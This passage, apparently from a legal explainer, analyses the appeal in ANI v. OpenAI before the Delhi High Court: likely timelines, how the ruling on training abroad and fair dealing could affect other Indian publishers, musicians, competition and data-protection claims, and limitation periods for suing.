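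In practice, lawyers and judges routinely rely on decisions in interim appeals. In paragraph 8 of the Delhi High Court judgment, Justice Bansal cites *Intex v. Ericsson* (2023), a Division Bench decision about interim orders in a patent dispute, on the value of foreign rulings in intellectual property cases. Sudheendra relies on *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), another interim appeal, to argue that an AI developer is not liable merely because it knows that users might infringe. Much of the law comes from interim appeals because many Indian intellectual property cases settle or stall before a final judgment.

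How much the ruling binds later cases will depend on how the judges word it. If they hold that copying onto a foreign server is never reproduction in India, single judges in Delhi will probably treat that as settled. If they hold only that ANI has not yet shown an infringing act in India, another publisher can bring the same claim with better evidence.

Lawyers already describe the July order more confidently than Justice Bansal did. In *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, Bhalla and Singhal, two lawyers at Ahlawat & Associates, expect other courts and litigants to use the order. They also write that the court refused to let ChatGPT's terms of use shield OpenAI, although the judge did not discuss those terms in his analysis. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Delhi High Court Lays Down India’s First Judicial Framework on Copyright* (2026) predicts that the decision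 will be "the foundational authority" for future AI disputes, but acknowledges that it does not decide even ANI's own suit. A publisher that relies on the finding about reach would do better to quote paragraph 55 directly, because otherwise the other side will point out how guarded it is.

The judge who tries ANI's suit can depart from any provisional finding of fact. Evidence at trial could well change the fair dealing analysis, which rests on OpenAI's admission of temporary storage, as Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* notes. A firm ruling on the law would be harder to depart from. If the Division Bench held that the Act does not cover storage abroad, ANI would probably need new facts, such as proof that OpenAI's crawlers had saved ANI's pages on computers in India.

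### How and when could the case reach the Supreme Court?

The loser in the Division Bench can ask the Supreme Court for special leave to appeal, normally within 90 days. The Supreme Court is often reluctant to take up interim disputes and may instead tell the trial judge to decide the case quickly. If it refuses leave without giving reasons, it does not endorse the Division Bench's view of the law, so other High Courts remain free to disagree.

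If the Supreme Court decides the question of reach, its statement of the law will bind every court in India. The Court could decide it sooner if publishers sue in several cities, because Article 139A of the Constitution lets it take over cases pending in different High Courts when they raise substantially the same important question of law.

The interim application took 20 months from filing to judgment, although the Supreme Court told judges in 2009 that they should normally decide whole copyright suits within four months. The appeal could be quicker, because the judges have a full set of written arguments and a 135-page judgment to start from, but much depends on the bench's workload. Live Law's *Delhi High Court Deprecates ANI's Conduct In Copyright Infringement Case* (2025) reports that a Division Bench rejected another of ANI's copyright appeals, against the website Dynamite News, 15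 days after the single judge's order. The appeals in *Intex*, by contrast, took eight years.

ANI appealed on 8 September, as Thapliyal (2026), in *ANI Moves Delhi High Court Against Rejection Of Interim Relief*, reported. The Commercial Courts Act asks appeal judges to try to finish within six months, which would mean early March 2027. If the appeal took another 20 months, the ruling would come in about May 2028. The later dates here are rough estimates:

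| Step | Formal limit or target | Realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Division Bench ruling | March 2027 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Request to the Supreme Court | 90 days after that ruling | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Supreme Court ruling, if it takes the case | None | 2029 or later |
| Judgment after trial in ANI's suit | None that judges reliably meet | 2028 to 2030 |

OpenAI filed its own challenge on 21 November, 120 days after the judgment. A party normally has 60 days to appeal against a commercial judgment, and that period ended on 22 September. The later date suggests that OpenAI filed an objection within ANI's appeal, since such objections have a separate deadline that judges can extend. If it instead filed an independent appeal, it would have to persuade the court to excuse the delay.

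ANI probably couldn't protect the finding on reach by withdrawing its appeal, because the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court decide a respondent's objection even after the appellant withdraws.

### Which other Indian disputes would it affect?

In April 2026, Sudheendra described ANI's suit as the only one in India about copyright and AI training, and no second suit appears to have been reported since. The most likely future claimants are the members of the three industry bodies that supported ANI in court.

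Book publishers have the most to lose if the court rules that Indian publishers cannot sue over training done abroad. In January 2025, the Federation of Indian Publishers told Reuters that OpenAI should license its members' books or delete them from its training data. Both demands concern training, and for most books a claim over the answers OpenAI's models give would be a poor substitute.

Members of the Digital News Publishers Association would keep a more useful claim, because newspapers could still sue over retrieved articles that appear in answers in India. They would gain little from their broader argument, reported by CMS, that storing an infringing copy even for a moment infringes copyright, because OpenAI stored the copies abroad.

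If the court rules that the Indian Copyright Act does not cover training abroad, the Indian Music Industry's members could still sue when a chatbot prints their lyrics in India, but they could not use the Act against a foreign company that trained a music generator on their recordings abroad. Singers have a separate remedy when software imitates their voices. In 2024, the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against companies that offered AI versions of his voice. He relied on his personality rights, which protect a person's name, likeness and voice from commercial use, so a ruling on copyright and training would not affect such claims.

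The actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan brought suits in Delhi in 2025 asking for the removal of AI-made videos. They also objected to a YouTube setting that lets users share their videos with other companies for AI training. OpenAI's appeal could matter a little to these suits if the actors relied on copyright in particular films, but their main claim is about their identities.

Competition law offers publishers another way to complain about AI summaries. In January 2022, the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, ordered an investigation into Google after a complaint by the Digital News Publishers Association. The association had complained about Google's use of news extracts in search results and the way it shared advertising revenue. Publishers could similarly argue that they must let Google's AI summarise their articles or risk losing visitors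 from Search.

The Competition Act allows the Commission to examine conduct outside India that harms competition in India. A ruling that Indian copyright law does not cover training done abroad would therefore give Google no defence to a competition complaint. A ruling that training is fair dealing might help Google slightly, because it could say that it had only used material the law lets it use. But a dominant company can abuse its position without infringing copyright. A similar complaint against OpenAI would be much harder to make, because publishers would first have to show that it dominates a market.

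The fair dealing ruling could also affect disputes about personal data. AZB & Partners note that India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act exempts some processing for "research, archiving or statistical purposes". A developer accused of training on personal data could cite Justice Bansal's broad definition of research. AZB & Partners also give the counterargument that copyright protects expression, while data protection law addresses harm to individuals. The counterargument seems stronger, because the exemption has its own conditions and does not let developers use the data to make decisions about a specific person. A Division Bench ruling that narrowed "research" would weaken the developer's argument further.

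### How long do publishers have to sue?

The three-year limit on claiming compensation runs from the date of each infringement. ANI's suit does not extend that limit for anyone else, including members of the associations that argued alongside ANI.

Only OpenAI knows when it copied a particular article, but the dates in the July judgment give a rough guide. If OpenAI made its last copies for GPT-4 in April 2022, the ordinary period for claiming damages ended in April 2025. If it made its last copies for GPT-4o in April 2024, that period will end in April 2027, probably before the Division Bench rules.

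A publisher could argue for more time in three ways, none of them certain to succeed. The first, and probably the best, is that OpenAI made new copies whenever it trained another model on the same archive. Justice Bansal's finding that even temporary storage is reproduction supports this argument, since a training run has to load the text into a computer's memory. But the publisher would need evidence that OpenAI reused its work.

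The second argument is that OpenAI infringes copyright for as long as it keeps the text. If a wrong is continuing, a new limitation period starts at every moment it continues. OpenAI would reply that it made each copy once and that only the effects continue. The Supreme Court distinguished continuing wrongs from continuing effects in *Balakrishna Savalram Pujari v. Shree Dnyaneshwar Maharaj Sansthan* (1959). The publisher could reasonably answer that Section 14 makes storing a work part of the reproduction right, but no Indian court has settled whether keeping training data is a continuing infringement.

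Finally, a publisher could argue that OpenAI concealed the copying. The limitation period would then run from when the publisher discovered the copying, or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Ignorance is hard to claim after November 2024, when ANI's suit made the allegation public, so the publisher should not count on being able to sue after November 2027.

Claims over answers are less urgent. Each infringing answer starts its own three-year limitation period, so a newspaper that finds in 2028 that ChatGPT is repeating its columns can still sue over those answers. It should save the prompts and results straight away, because a later model may respond differently.

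Competition complaints also have a time limit. Since 2023, a complainant has normally had three years to complain to the Commission, although it can accept a late complaint if there was good reason for the delay.

### Should a publisher sue now or wait?

A publisher that wants damages for copying up to April 2024 should probably sue before April 2027. Waiting for the Division Bench to rule would save money if OpenAI won, but the publisher's claim could expire in the meantime, even if ANI won on every issue.

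The publisher could delay the expense of a full trial by filing both claims and asking the judge to postpone the training claim until the appeal ends. It would still have to pay lawyers to prepare the suit, plus court fees, which in Delhi are roughly 1% of the damages claimed, or about $75,000 on a $7.5 million claim. A publisher with weak evidence of copying might reasonably decide that suing isn't worth the expense.

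It should also allow time for mediation. The Commercial Courts Act requires a claimant to try mediation before suing unless the claimant seeks urgent relief. Time spent in mediation does not count towards the three years. A private agreement with OpenAI to suspend the time limit would be much riskier. Parties in America often sign such agreements, but Indian judges must dismiss a late claim even if the defendant does not object.

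The choice of defendant also matters. OpenAI told the Delhi court that the company ANI sued does not run ChatGPT and neither owns nor leases the servers holding the training data, according to CMS. If a publisher sues one OpenAI company and later adds another, the claim against the second ordinarily counts as starting on the date it was added. The judge can excuse an honest mistake, but it would be safer to name at the start every company that might be responsible.

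Waiting makes more sense for a publisher whose main concern is a newer model. If a developer first copied the publisher's work in 2026, the publisher has until 2029 to claim damages, and the Division Bench will probably have ruled by then. In the meantime, the publisher can gather evidence and block the developer's crawlers. Waiting too long could weaken a request for an interim injunction, though, because a judge may doubt that the harm is urgent if the publisher has tolerated the copying for years.
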